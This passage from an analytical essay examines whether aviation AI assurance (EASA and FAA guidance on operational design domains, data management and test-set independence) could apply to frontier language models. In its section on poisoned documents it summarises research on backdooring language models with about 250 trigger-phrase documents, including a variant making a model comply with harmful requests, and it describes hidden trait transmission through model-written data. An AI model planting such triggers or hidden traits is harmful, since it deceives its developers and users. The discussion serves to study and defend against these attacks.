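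If the account is right, EASA would assess the application, not the frontier model by itself. A program that uses a language model to find the right page of a maintenance manual has a specific job and a defined context, while a general assistant that answers whatever a pilot asks has neither, even if both run on the same model. A frontier developer could therefore supply part of an approved product without getting its model approved as a general-purpose system.

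The blog post also describes a new "net safety benefit" rule, under which an EASA board could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system clearly made operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed minimum. The rule might allow a learned component in a function that would otherwise need Level B, depending on where EASA sets the minimum and whether it still excludes Level B.

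The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, has objected to some features typical of language models. It told Halldale that AI may make up answers without telling the user, and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The association was discussing AI in general, and the NPA leaves generative AI for later, so these remarks are more relevant to future rules. Its demand for understandable processing would also be hard to meet for the landing system's neural network, which EASA's process is meant to accommodate.

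Frontier models could also enter aviation as tools that people use. EASA argued in September 2026 that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified according to the risk. For example, if an engineer asked an assistant to draft a maintenance procedure and a colleague checked every step against the manufacturer's manual, the assistant might need no learning assurance. Safety would then depend on the colleague, who may check less carefully after many good drafts.

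### The American approach

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes its guidance before approving applications, while the FAA learns from individual projects and expects general standards to follow. An American applicant proposes a particular system, and the applicant and the FAA record the agreed method in an Issue Paper, which plays a similar role to EASA's Certification Review Item.

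The main example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins, an avionics company, replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network. It chose a Level D function so that a bad recommendation would do little harm while the company and the FAA worked out what evidence a network needs. Collins described the network's design, ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an Issue Paper on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

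The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety has some of the same limits as EASA's guidance. It separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and the first approvals are for learned AI. It recommends starting with less critical uses and calls for developers to trace AI decisions to requirements. The principles Bezzecchi and colleagues list from the roadmap don't exclude language models by name, so a company could propose one for an advisory function without waiting for the FAA to extend a list of permitted techniques. The company would still have to produce the evidence, and the Collins example offers limited help. The Collins network imitates an existing algorithm, which can supply the correct answer for any input engineers want to test, but a general-purpose assistant has no such reference.

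## Can requirements be written for a model with open-ended uses?

Frontier developers can write requirements for a specific product built on a general model, such as a program that finds the right page of a maintenance manual. For a general assistant, they can list things it must never do, but stating the conditions in which it should work is much harder. EASA's process depends on a description of those conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), because the applicant uses it to decide what data to collect and to measure test coverage.

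According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 treats the ODD, together with the operating conditions of the whole system, as a "proxy" for traceability. An applicant cannot show which requirement led to a particular output, but can show that the model was developed and tested for the conditions under which it produced that output.

### How engineers build an ODD

Engineers start from the conditions in which the whole system will operate. They trace the model's operating parameters back to these conditions and add others that matter only to the model, such as blur from a vibrating camera. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining operational design domains in aviation through explicit parameters and categories of data. Developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios instead, such as a cyclist crossing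 at a junction.

The range allowed for one parameter can depend on the value of another. The glide slopes allowed for Daedalean's landing system correspond to heights of about 530 to 1,700 feet at 2 nautical miles from the runway, and about 80 to 260 feet at 0.3 nautical miles. An aircraft 2 nautical miles out at 100 feet is therefore outside the domain, even though each value occurs within it separately. Engineers who ignored this would mistake the lack of images of such approaches for a gap in the data.

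EASA also asks applicants to define normal data, rare values of one parameter, rare combinations of several, and combinations that cannot happen. Some parameters, such as weather or time of year, have no natural scale, so engineers have to define them in words.

### How much the tests cover

The landing system has eight parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into ten bands, would give 10^10 cells, one for every combination of bands. Measuring an error rate of around 1 per cent takes something like 1,000 images, so measuring it in every cell would take 10^13 images. Daedalean's camera, at six images a second, would need more than 50,000 years to record them.

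EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of parameters (LM-16), which here means 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total. Every image has a value for all ten parameters, so it counts towards 45 of these combinations. If 100,000 images were spread evenly, each combination would have 1,000.

Covering every pair of parameter values once takes at least 100 tests, and about 120 well-chosen tests would be enough, though they would reach only 120 of the 10^10 cells. Testing only pairs is reasonable if most failures depend on one or two conditions. Testing every group of three parameters would mean covering 120,000 combinations of values.

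The result also depends on the width of the bands. With five bands per parameter there would be only 1,125 pair combinations, so the same images would appear to cover the ODD more thoroughly. If one band ran from dusk to noon, testers could fill it using only pictures taken at noon. Under EASA's guidance, the number of bands depends on the precision each parameter needs, which the applicant has to justify.

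These counts are useful only if the parameters capture what makes the task difficult. The landing system's parameters do this fairly well, because light, distance and angle account for much of the variation between runway pictures. They leave out backgrounds, which is a real but fairly narrow gap.

### Trying the same for a general assistant

Someone writing an ODD for a general assistant might start with parameters like these:

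| Parameter | Possible bands | What the bands miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, French, Hindi | Slang, mixed languages, text in code |
| Subject | Medicine, law, cooking | A medical question inside a short story |
| Task | Translate, summarise, advise | Tasks that users have yet to invent |
| Length | Under 100 words, under 1,000 words | A single "not" that reverses the meaning |
| User's purpose | Harmless, harmful | The model usually cannot see it |

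Two pictures taken in the same weather, at the same distance and angle, pose nearly the same problem for a runway detector, but two prompts in the same cell may have little in common that matters. Suppose one user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol, and another asks about ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Both are short medical questions in English from people with ordinary motives. The first combination is usually safe for adults, while the second can cause serious bleeding. Testers could fill the cell with thousands of questions like the first and never discover that the model gets the second one wrong.

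Developers could add a parameter for the drugs involved, but 1,000 common drugs form 499,500 pairs, over 100 times the 4,500 combinations in the previous example. Those pairs would cover one type of question in one subject, without accounting for doses, ages or other illnesses. Other subjects would need different parameters, and there is no agreed list of them.

Engineers can also derive an ODD from data, by treating a condition as inside the domain if it is close enough to recorded examples. For an assistant, they could convert past conversations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for regions the tests had missed. But the two drug questions share nearly all their words and would probably be close together, so a test of one would seem to cover the other. The recorded conversations would also include attempts at misuse, and someone would have to decide which of these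 belonged in the domain.

A random sample of real conversations would avoid the need for cells. If 3,000 sampled conversations contained no failures, developers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000 during the sampling period. This is useful for common failures, but rare ones also matter when usage is high. An assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day and failed dangerously in 1 out of 10 million would do so ten times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher, someone would have to judge about 30 million conversations and find no such failure.

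### Uses that appear after release

Under DA-02, the applicant starts from the functions that the surrounding system assigns to the model. A general assistant has no fixed set of functions, so the developer cannot determine how severe its failures would be. Omitting one line from a summary of a film review harms nobody, but the same omission from a summary of a patient's allergies could be fatal. EASA would require much more work for the second use, even if the model and its error rate were identical.

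Customers also find new uses after release, some of which need only a new prompt. A frontier developer could send each new use for safety assessment, as EASA asks applicants to do with requirements that emerge late (DA-08 and DA-09). But the developer would first have to find out about the use, and people might already be relying on it during the assessment, whereas in aviation approval normally comes before operation.

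EASA also asks applicants to record data in service and use thresholds set in advance to check that their assumptions about the ODD still hold. For the landing system, this could reveal a gradual change, such as more evening flights than expected. An assistant's developer could look for growing groups of unfamiliar conversations, but without an ODD, the developer could not tell whether the assistant was being used outside its limits or doing what customers bought it for.

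### Abilities that nobody specified

The last checks in the W are meant to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. EASA expects technical explanations of how the model works to add to that confidence, but does not ask for proof. According to mefby, EASA accepts in Proposed Issue 03 that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known limits.

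Requirements are easier to write for the landing system's networks because, whatever the input, they can only report runway positions in an image. They may miss a runway, report one that does not exist or misplace a runway's corners. Engineers can list these failures, estimate how often each happens and calculate its effect on the aircraft.

A language model can produce any text, which may include things nobody set out to teach it, and an agent can take any action its tools allow. Engineers can search the altitude alerter's code for parts that serve no requirement, but they cannot do the same with a model's weights. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report for the security company Trail of Bits, states that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

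Some dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from ones that developers want. A model must recognise a security flaw to repair it, and attackers need the same skill. Good results on a requirement to find and fix flaws would therefore be evidence of a dangerous ability too. A runway detector does not pose this problem, because getting better at finding runways does not make it better at anything harmful.

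### Whether assurance needs a stated use

Khlaaf argues that it is impractical to evaluate the risks of a general model with no defined domain of use, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard way to approve a generic vehicle. She considers it unproductive to insist on first solving the evaluation of general models for every conceivable task, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

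To support these assessments, she adapted the ODD from self-driving cars to AI in general. Her version has five categories: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data or money. Assessors consider every category, even those that do not seem risky, then estimate the probability and severity of each hazard they find and multiply the two.

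Khlaaf's lists, which she offers as a starting point, include 17 application areas, 16 roles for people and 19 protected characteristics. A large team could consider all 5,168 combinations one by one, but a single combination, such as law, end user and age, covers an enormous range of possible conversations. The categories help people think of hazards they might have overlooked, but unlike EASA's ODD, they do not divide the model's inputs into ranges whose coverage testers could measure. Khlaaf also acknowledges that developers cannot quantify novel failures of machine-learning models as they can for conventional control systems, which makes the probabilities uncertain.

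In comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the company Trail of Bits said that without legal standards, accountability practices can have a meaningful impact only by assessing claims that developers have already specified and by supporting arguments about the system's risks. If a developer never states what its model is for, an auditor has little to check.

One objection to Khlaaf's view is that engineers already assure some general-purpose products, so having many uses is not enough to rule out assurance. An aeroplane may carry passengers or cargo to thousands of destinations, and a processor can run any program. EASA's hardware guidance covers ready-made chips that their makers did not design for a specific aircraft function.

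Aeroplanes and processors have specifications that hold whatever the use. An aeroplane's speed and load limits are the same whoever is on board, and a processor's manual states the result of each instruction. If someone found a comparable description of a language model, such as a few measurable properties that predicted when its answers were reliable, a developer might be able to assure the model once for many uses. No such description is available for today's frontier models, so Khlaaf's argument is persuasive for the general assistant as a whole. It does not settle how much assurance developers could give for particular behaviours or deployments.

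### Stating what the model must not do

Developers could specify forbidden behaviour instead of intended uses. For example, they could require that a model never give instructions for making a nerve agent. They can write this requirement without knowing who will use the model or for what, and it can apply to every product built on the model. Regulators would probably welcome a list of such requirements, since EASA suggested in September 2026 that regulators ask applicants what a system should not be used for.

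A single forbidden answer shows that the model does not meet the requirement, but showing that it does is much harder. The request could come in any language, in pieces spread over several conversations, or as part of a novel. If 3,000 test prompts produce no forbidden answer, the testers have learned only about prompts chosen in the same way, while an attacker will look for prompts the tests missed.

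Deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour are still valuable because they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit. AI developers usually call this red teaming, but Khlaaf considers it closer to stress testing, in which engineers use extreme inputs to find unknown failures. EASA asks for something similar in LM-13, which includes adversarial tests that do not come from the requirements.

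Even so, a list of prohibitions does not cover a harmful ability that neither its writers nor the testers thought of, and EASA's demand for confidence that unintended behaviour is absent mainly concerns such gaps. The list can also be hard to apply. Instructions for picking a lock may be fine to give a trainee locksmith and harmful to give a burglar, and the model may receive the same request from both.

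Khlaaf also objects to treating good behaviour as the whole of safety. She regards a model's alignment with human values as a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do to satisfy people's needs. Safety engineers also consider what harm could follow when a system meets its requirements. An AI medical assistant might follow its developer's rules perfectly and still cause harm if patients stopped seeing their doctors because its answers were so convenient.

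### Writing requirements for each deployment

Requirements are easier to write for a single product than for the model itself. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to help mechanics search a 5,000-page maintenance manual, and allows it to answer only with a page number. The ODD could include the aircraft type, the edition of the manual, the chapter, the kind of question and the mechanic's first language. EASA asks applicants to consider such differences among users, for instance accents, where they matter. If experts wrote ten questions for each page, the testers would have 50,000 questions with known answers.

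Restricting the program's output to page numbers makes its unintended behaviours much easier to list. It can give the wrong page or no page, and safety assessors can consider what a mechanic would do in each case. If the same model, using the same manual, wrote an answer in its own words, it might give the tightening force for a bolt on a different engine, with nothing to show that it was wrong.

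This fits EASA's demand better than a list of prohibitions does, and it is close to what Khlaaf recommends. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as a deployment. A company selling a public assistant might describe its single intended use as "answering people's questions", which would bring back all the problems of an unlimited domain.

Even narrow products built on a general model raise practical difficulties. When an applicant reuses an existing model, EASA asks it to compare the model's original ODD with that of the new product, but a general model may have no original ODD. EASA also asks applicants to prepare to deactivate functions they do not use, but a general model's unused abilities remain in its weights. Each product also needs its own assessment, so a developer with 100,000 business customers would have to leave nearly all of this work to them.

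### Limiting the model from outside

Engineers can also restrict what reaches the model and what its outputs can do. If an input may fall outside the ODD, EASA expects applicants to use monitoring, backup functions or both to keep the operation safe. It warns that monitoring is much more complicated for inputs such as images and human language. A filter that recognises dangerous prompts is usually a learned model itself, so it needs its own ODD and test data.

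Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations and a filter misses 1 per cent of these cases. If the two errors are independent, a bad answer gets through once in a million conversations. If the same unusual wording causes both to fail, the rate may be close to 1 in 10,000. EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two parts' errors are uncorrelated. This check would be especially important if the developer had trained the filter on similar text or built it from the same model.

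Ordinary software can set firmer limits. A short program can reject any page number that is not in the manual, and an agent without email access cannot send email, whatever its weights contain. Engineers can assure these controls conventionally, by tracing requirements to code. For the behaviours the controls block, this assurance provides better evidence than any number of tests on the model.

But such limits become weaker as the model's job becomes broader. If a company lets an agent edit its software, a conventional program can confine the agent to certain files and run the existing tests on each change, but it cannot reliably detect subtle security flaws in changes that pass those tests. The company would need a person to review the changes, or it would have to rely on the agent's judgement, which would again need requirements.

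## Can data management cover a web-scale pretraining corpus?

A developer can record where each page in a pretraining corpus came from and how programs processed it, and several open projects already do this at modest cost. Showing that the corpus is accurate, complete and representative is harder, because in EASA's process these properties depend on what the model is for.

In Issue 02 of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA expects the applicant to write data quality requirements (DA-04) for each type of data that represents a parameter of the operational design domain (ODD). A developer without an ODD can still write the requirements about records, such as origin and traceability, but has no parameters to write the others for.

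### From web pages to a training set

Most open corpora start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Its software downloads pages from a list of known addresses, collects the links on them and follows some of those. The April 2024 crawl contained 2.7 billion pages.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, describes the next steps. They began with 96 crawls and ended with 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Their programs first dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist, then extracted the main text of each remaining page, without menus or advertisements. They kept pages that a small classifier gave at least a 0.65 probability of being in English. Simple rules then removed pages with signs of poor quality, such as many repeated lines.

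The next step was deduplication, which has to find near copies as well as exact ones. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so FineWeb used MinHash. This method treats a page as a set of five-word sequences and defines the similarity s of two pages as the share of sequences they have in common. A suitable random function gives both pages the same value with probability s. FineWeb used 112 such functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight values matched in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14, which is about 5 per cent at a similarity of 0.5, 77 per cent at 0.75 and 99 per cent at 0.85.

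The FineWeb team deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in the dataset many times. They had tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, which left about 4 trillion tokens, but small models trained on the result did no better than models trained on text with no deduplication. The process had removed most of the good pages from older crawls because newer crawls contained copies, and the remaining text was poor.

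Developers then mix web text with other material. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, built the three-trillion-token corpus *Dolma* (published in 2024) from web pages, scientific papers, computer code, public-domain books, Reddit posts and encyclopedia articles. For Olmo 3, a family of models released with its data and code in November 2025, Ai2 sorted web pages by topic and quality, then trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to choose the proportions.

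### Origin and traceability

For traceability, EASA asks for an unambiguous link from the data sets back to the source data, including every intermediate version, and for each operation to be reproducible (DM-07). FineWeb meets much of this requirement. Each document carries its web address, the crawl date and the location of the archive file that holds the original page, and Hugging Face published the processing code. An engineer who finds a strange document can fetch the page as Common Crawl captured it and rerun the same processing steps.

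Storing the records costs little compared with training. FineWeb is about 44 terabytes, which would cost under $1,000 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. The raw pages cost more to store, since one crawl can run to several hundred terabytes before compression, but Common Crawl already keeps them.

*OLMoTrace*, a tool that Liu and colleagues at Ai2 published in 2025, finds long passages in an Olmo model's response that occur word for word in the training text. It searches more than four trillion tokens in a few seconds. This goes beyond EASA's process, which does not require a link from a model's output to its data. A match shows that the passage was in the corpus, but not that it caused the response.

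An engineer cannot tell from a web address who wrote the text, when they wrote it, or whether they copied it from elsewhere. EASA's data quality requirements include timeliness, meaning confidence that the data applies to the period of intended use. The date in FineWeb is when Common Crawl saved the page, and a page saved in 2024 may give a drug dose that doctors abandoned in 2005.

Reproducing the corpus exactly is possible but needs some care. Deduplication gives the same result only if the developer records the random functions and the order in which it processed pages. When a classifier runs on different hardware, rounding differences can push a borderline page across the threshold. If this happened to one page in a million, a corpus of 10 billion pages would differ by 10,000 pages. Storing each page's score with the page solves this problem, because nobody has to recompute the score.

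The requirement to keep every version of the data retrievable (CM-01) is harder to reconcile with web data. People can ask a developer to delete their personal data, and publishers can demand that it remove their work. After enough deletions, the archived corpus no longer matches the one the model was trained on. The developer can log what it removed and keep a checksum, a short code computed from the text, but nobody can read a deleted page from its checksum.

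The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale it wants a stricter rule, under which developers could use the operational data pilots generate only with the pilots' specific collective consent. Very little of a web corpus would meet a similar consent requirement.

### What closed developers disclose

The leading companies publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of how the company built its data set, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek reported how many tokens it trained V3 on but did not list the sources. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, name broad categories such as public web pages, licensed data, data from users who allow it, and text generated by its own models.

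The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Providers name the large public data sets they used and give the amount of text in one of three bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. They also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, and report whether they used model-written data. The summary mainly helps people such as copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work. It names sites but not pages, and nobody could rebuild or audit a corpus from it.

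An applicant must show its evidence to the regulator, though, but need not publish it. Closed developers may hold records as good as FineWeb's, since they need them to debug their own training. Outsiders cannot check this, and companies that never planned for a regulator's inspection may lack records of the early stages.

### Accuracy

For a runway image, accuracy means that the marked corners match the runway's corners. The nearest equivalent for a web page would be that its claims are true, but nobody can check 15 trillion tokens for truth. Developers also wouldn't want to remove every false statement, because a model that had never seen a common myth would be bad at correcting it. Accuracy could instead mean that the corpus contains a faithful copy of each page, which a program can check.

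Developers use quality scores instead. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate about half a million pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it on the whole of FineWeb, which took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about $18,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens, and models trained on these did markedly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

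A developer can have a classifier score every document, but the score is a poor measure of accuracy. A well-written textbook chapter with a wrong formula would probably score high, and the classifier and the model it imitates can both err in the same direction.

Reviewers who read 3,000 randomly chosen pages can estimate the share with a common defect to within about two percentage points, whether the corpus has a million pages or 10 billion. A developer could use such a sample to show that, say, fewer than 5 per cent of pages were advertising.

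Cleaning can also introduce faults, and EASA says applicants should look for errors made by people or tools during the process. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers had removed pages containing any word on a blocklist. The filter worked as written and every step was reproducible, but the paper found that it disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

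### What a corpus should represent

The landing system's developers can check representativeness by comparing their data with the conditions they expect in operation. That comparison needs a reference distribution, which comes from the ODD.

A general assistant's training corpus could be meant to represent the web, what people say and write in general, or the requests that users will send. Hindi accounts for well under 1 per cent of web pages, although roughly 600 million people speak it. A corpus with 0.2 per cent Hindi might therefore represent the web well but not the world's population, and whether it represents the assistant's users depends on where the company sells the product. Most web pages are also unlike requests to an assistant, so a representative sample of the web would be a poor sample of the model's inputs, whatever its mix of languages.

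EASA's suggested function for telling suitable data from unsuitable data does not help here, because checking it requires examples of unsuitable data. No text is unsuitable for an assistant meant to handle any text, so a function that accepted everything would pass the check.

The same problem prevents reviewers from assessing completeness. They can find that a corpus has little material on Estonian tax law, for example, but they cannot decide whether this is a gap until somebody says whether the model should answer questions about it. EASA regards obtaining reliable information about distributions in the ODD as one of the main difficulties, even when an ODD exists.

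Developers choose data mixtures by how well the resulting models perform. Ai2, for example, chose the proportions for Olmo 3 to get the best scores and had no reason to match them to some population. Galibert and colleagues advised starting from the ODD and then using the trained model's behaviour to correct the data. Frontier developers are very good at the second step but have hardly any ODD to start from. Their method finds weaknesses that their tests happen to measure, so the choice of tests largely takes the place of an ODD, usually without anyone reviewing it as a statement of intended use.

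EASA asks for the training, validation and test sets all to be representative. One could argue that the training data need not be if the test data are, just as a student can prepare for an exam with material quite unlike the questions. This is a reasonable view of pretraining, and much of the success of language models supports it. But accepting it would make assurance depend almost entirely on the test set, which has to be independent of a corpus that contains much of the public web.

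### Poisoned documents

EASA separates accidental corruption from deliberate attack. DA-04 covers data that changes during storage, processing or transmission, and checksums detect most of these changes. Information security objectives cover data poisoning, which EASA describes as unauthorised alteration of the data sets.

Checksums also help against some attacks. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images to later downloaders. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent of one collection. If the makers had published a checksum for each image, downloaders could have detected the change.

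Checksums do not help if a page was already malicious when the crawler first saved it. The author was free to write the page, so nobody has altered the data set without authorisation, and the page's record of origin may be perfect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such pages an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document linked a trigger phrase to random text, to make the model produce gibberish when it met the phrase and behave normally otherwise. For the two smallest sizes, the team also halved and doubled the amount of clean data. They trained every combination three times, making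 72 models.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack was unreliable, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no harder to poison. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of that model's training tokens. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus, in which case larger corpora would be safer.

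The experiment has important limits. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and nobody has shown publicly that the number of documents needed stays constant at their size. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. But the team found that the number of documents mattered more than the percentage in smaller fine-tuning experiments too, including one in which the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers placed the pretraining documents straight into the training data, so the documents never passed through a developer's web-page filters, which are meant to catch pages of random text. Later training might also weaken the behaviour.

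Even so, the result matters for anyone who checks data by sampling. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 bad ones. A random sample of a million documents has only a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers would need to read about 120 million documents, or 1.2 per cent of the corpus. At a minute each, this would take 1,000 people about a year, and they would still have to recognise a bad document. The strictest quality limit in ISO 2859-1, the sampling standard Daedalean used for its runway labels, is 0.01 per cent, which is 4,000 times the rate of bad documents in this example.

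Automatic screening of every document is more promising, partly because discarding some good documents by mistake does little harm. A filter that wrongly flagged one good document in a thousand would flag 10 million, and the developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1 per cent of the corpus. If the filter caught 90 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker would need to place ten times as many to get the same number through. Screening thus makes an attack harder, but the developer has to know roughly what to look for, and can't treat the absence of alarms as evidence that the corpus is clean.

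### Text written by models

EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps in real data, and names simulations, digital twins and virtual sensors as sources. Engineers can compare a simulated camera image with a real one, or check a simulator's physics. For neural networks that imitate an existing model, EASA even allows a test set made entirely of the existing model's output, since that model supplies the correct answers.

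Language model developers also train on large amounts of synthetic text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* of December 2024 describes a model with 14 billion weights whose pretraining mixture was 40 per cent synthetic text and 15 per cent rewritten web pages. Synthetic text can be better documented than web text, because the developer knows which model, instructions and source page, if any, produced each document. But the generating model has no outside reference that settles whether its text is correct, and its own training data become part of the text's origin. If another company owns that model and keeps its training data secret, the developer cannot trace the origin any further.

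Data management may need to record which model generated a text, even when the text looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though a reviewer would have found no mention of owls in them. The effect appeared when both models came from the same or a very similar original model and generally disappeared otherwise. These were fine-tuning experiments, so they are weak evidence about a whole pretraining corpus.

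Model-written text also gets into a corpus unintentionally. Dodge and colleagues found machine-translated patents in C4 before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and model-written text has become more common since. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's web data contained a substantial number of answers from OpenAI's models. Detectors of model-written text are unreliable, especially on edited text, so a developer can't label these pages with confidence.

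Researchers dispute how much this harms a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that quality collapsed, with rare kinds of content disappearing first. That would damage completeness where it is hardest to measure. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a reply from the same year, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the damage stayed limited when synthetic text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Their setup is closer to what developers do, so total collapse seems unlikely, although neither result rules out a gradual loss of unusual material.

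### Moving the origin

When data come from outside the applicant's organisation, for instance from an open source or a contracted supplier, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage of the pipeline as the origin. This allowance does not fully remove the provenance problem, because the applicant must also explain how the source was managed between the real origin and the new one.

A frontier developer could declare that its data originate in Common Crawl's archive and trace everything from there. Common Crawl publishes its files with addresses, dates and checksums, so the developer could explain fairly well how a page got from its website to the archive. On a lenient reading, this would satisfy the requirement for a known origin.

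Starting the developer's data records at the Common Crawl download would give the regulator little of the confidence that EASA's allowance for external sources provides in aviation. One of EASA's examples of an external source is weather data from a meteorological office. The office calibrates its instruments, checks its records and answers for them under a contract, so an airline can reasonably start its own records at delivery. Common Crawl saves the pages it finds and does not promise that any of them are true or harmless. The developer would still have to verify the data's accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and a poisoned page would enter the records with an approved origin.

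Developers could instead choose sources that someone is accountable for, but they would have much less text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) and trained two models with 7 billion weights on one and two trillion tokens of it. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were then about two years old. That was better than many people expected, but well behind the frontier. The licences establish that developers may use the text but don't guarantee its accuracy, so a government leaflet with a clear licence can still contain an out-of-date drug dose.

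## Can test data be kept independent of training data?

Developers can keep test data independent of training data if someone writes new questions, keeps them secret and uses them once. Publishing the questions, or using their scores to choose between models, weakens that independence. Nobody can reliably tell from the finished model how much independence remains.

In Issue 02, EASA says that for safety-related applications the test set must share no data points with the training or validation data. Its definition of independent data sets also includes "a certain level of statistical independence". Near copies, such as neighbouring pictures from Daedalean's camera, would lack that independence. For less critical applications, EASA may accept a certain ratio of common data. However critical the application, going back to an earlier step in the process may invalidate the test set.

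A data point is easy to define for a runway detector but harder to define for text. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an argument that whether something is in the training set can be "blurry" for natural language. A school problem about a train's average speed exists in thousands of versions, so a model may have learned the pattern without having seen the exact question. Users also ask questions that already have answers on the web, so a test that excluded them would be unlike real use. A developer could report results separately for questions with and without answers on the web, much as Daedalean reserved some runways for testing although its system may also land at runways it was trained on.

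### How benchmarks lose their independence

Frontier developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Many are public so that anyone can check the results. If someone copies the questions into a code repository or a blog post, a crawler can save the page, and the questions can end up in the next model's training data. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) say in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that this happens routinely.

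Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data leaves paraphrases, such as a maths problem with new names and numbers. Translations are harder to find because they may share no words with the original, a problem that *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines in Arabic text. A forum post may also explain the answer to a test question without including the question.

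Shihab and colleagues compared the traces that different kinds of exposure to test questions leave in a model. They continued training a 160-million-weight model on ordinary text mixed with 200 questions from a reading benchmark, and held back another 200. In separate runs, they used exact copies, paraphrases, word-shuffled versions, and answers alone. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then shuffled text. Answers alone also seemed to leave a trace, but the same difference appeared in runs without any of the material. The experiment was small, and a trace in a model's probabilities doesn't show how much its score has risen.

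Later training may also reduce the effect of contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination* describes a study of code models in which training on questions together with their answers had a substantial effect on models used straight after pretraining, but a limited effect on models that were fine-tuned first.

Test data can lose its independence even if none of its questions enter the training data. Ai2 chose the data mixture for Olmo 3 by comparing benchmark scores, and under EASA's definitions a benchmark used this way is a validation set. Its scores will tend to be too high for the same reason as in the earlier example of the team that picked the best of 20 models.

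Chatbot Arena shows that this can happen even with questions nobody could have trained on. Visitors to the site type their own prompts and choose between two anonymous answers, and the site ranks models by these choices. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then submitted their own variants to the real site and found that a company could get a higher score this way even when its variants were identical or only slightly different.

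Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed visitors the companies' closed models more often than open ones, so those companies received more data about what visitors ask and prefer. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the researchers concluded that developers were fitting their models to the Arena instead of improving the models' general quality.

### What detection methods can find

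The simplest check is to search the training corpus for pieces of each test question. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character stretches from each question and looked for them in the training text. Only someone with the corpus can do this, and rewording defeats it. A search for runs of 13 identical words will miss a copy with every tenth word changed. The check can also raise false alarms, since a question that quotes a famous speech will match many pages unrelated to the test.

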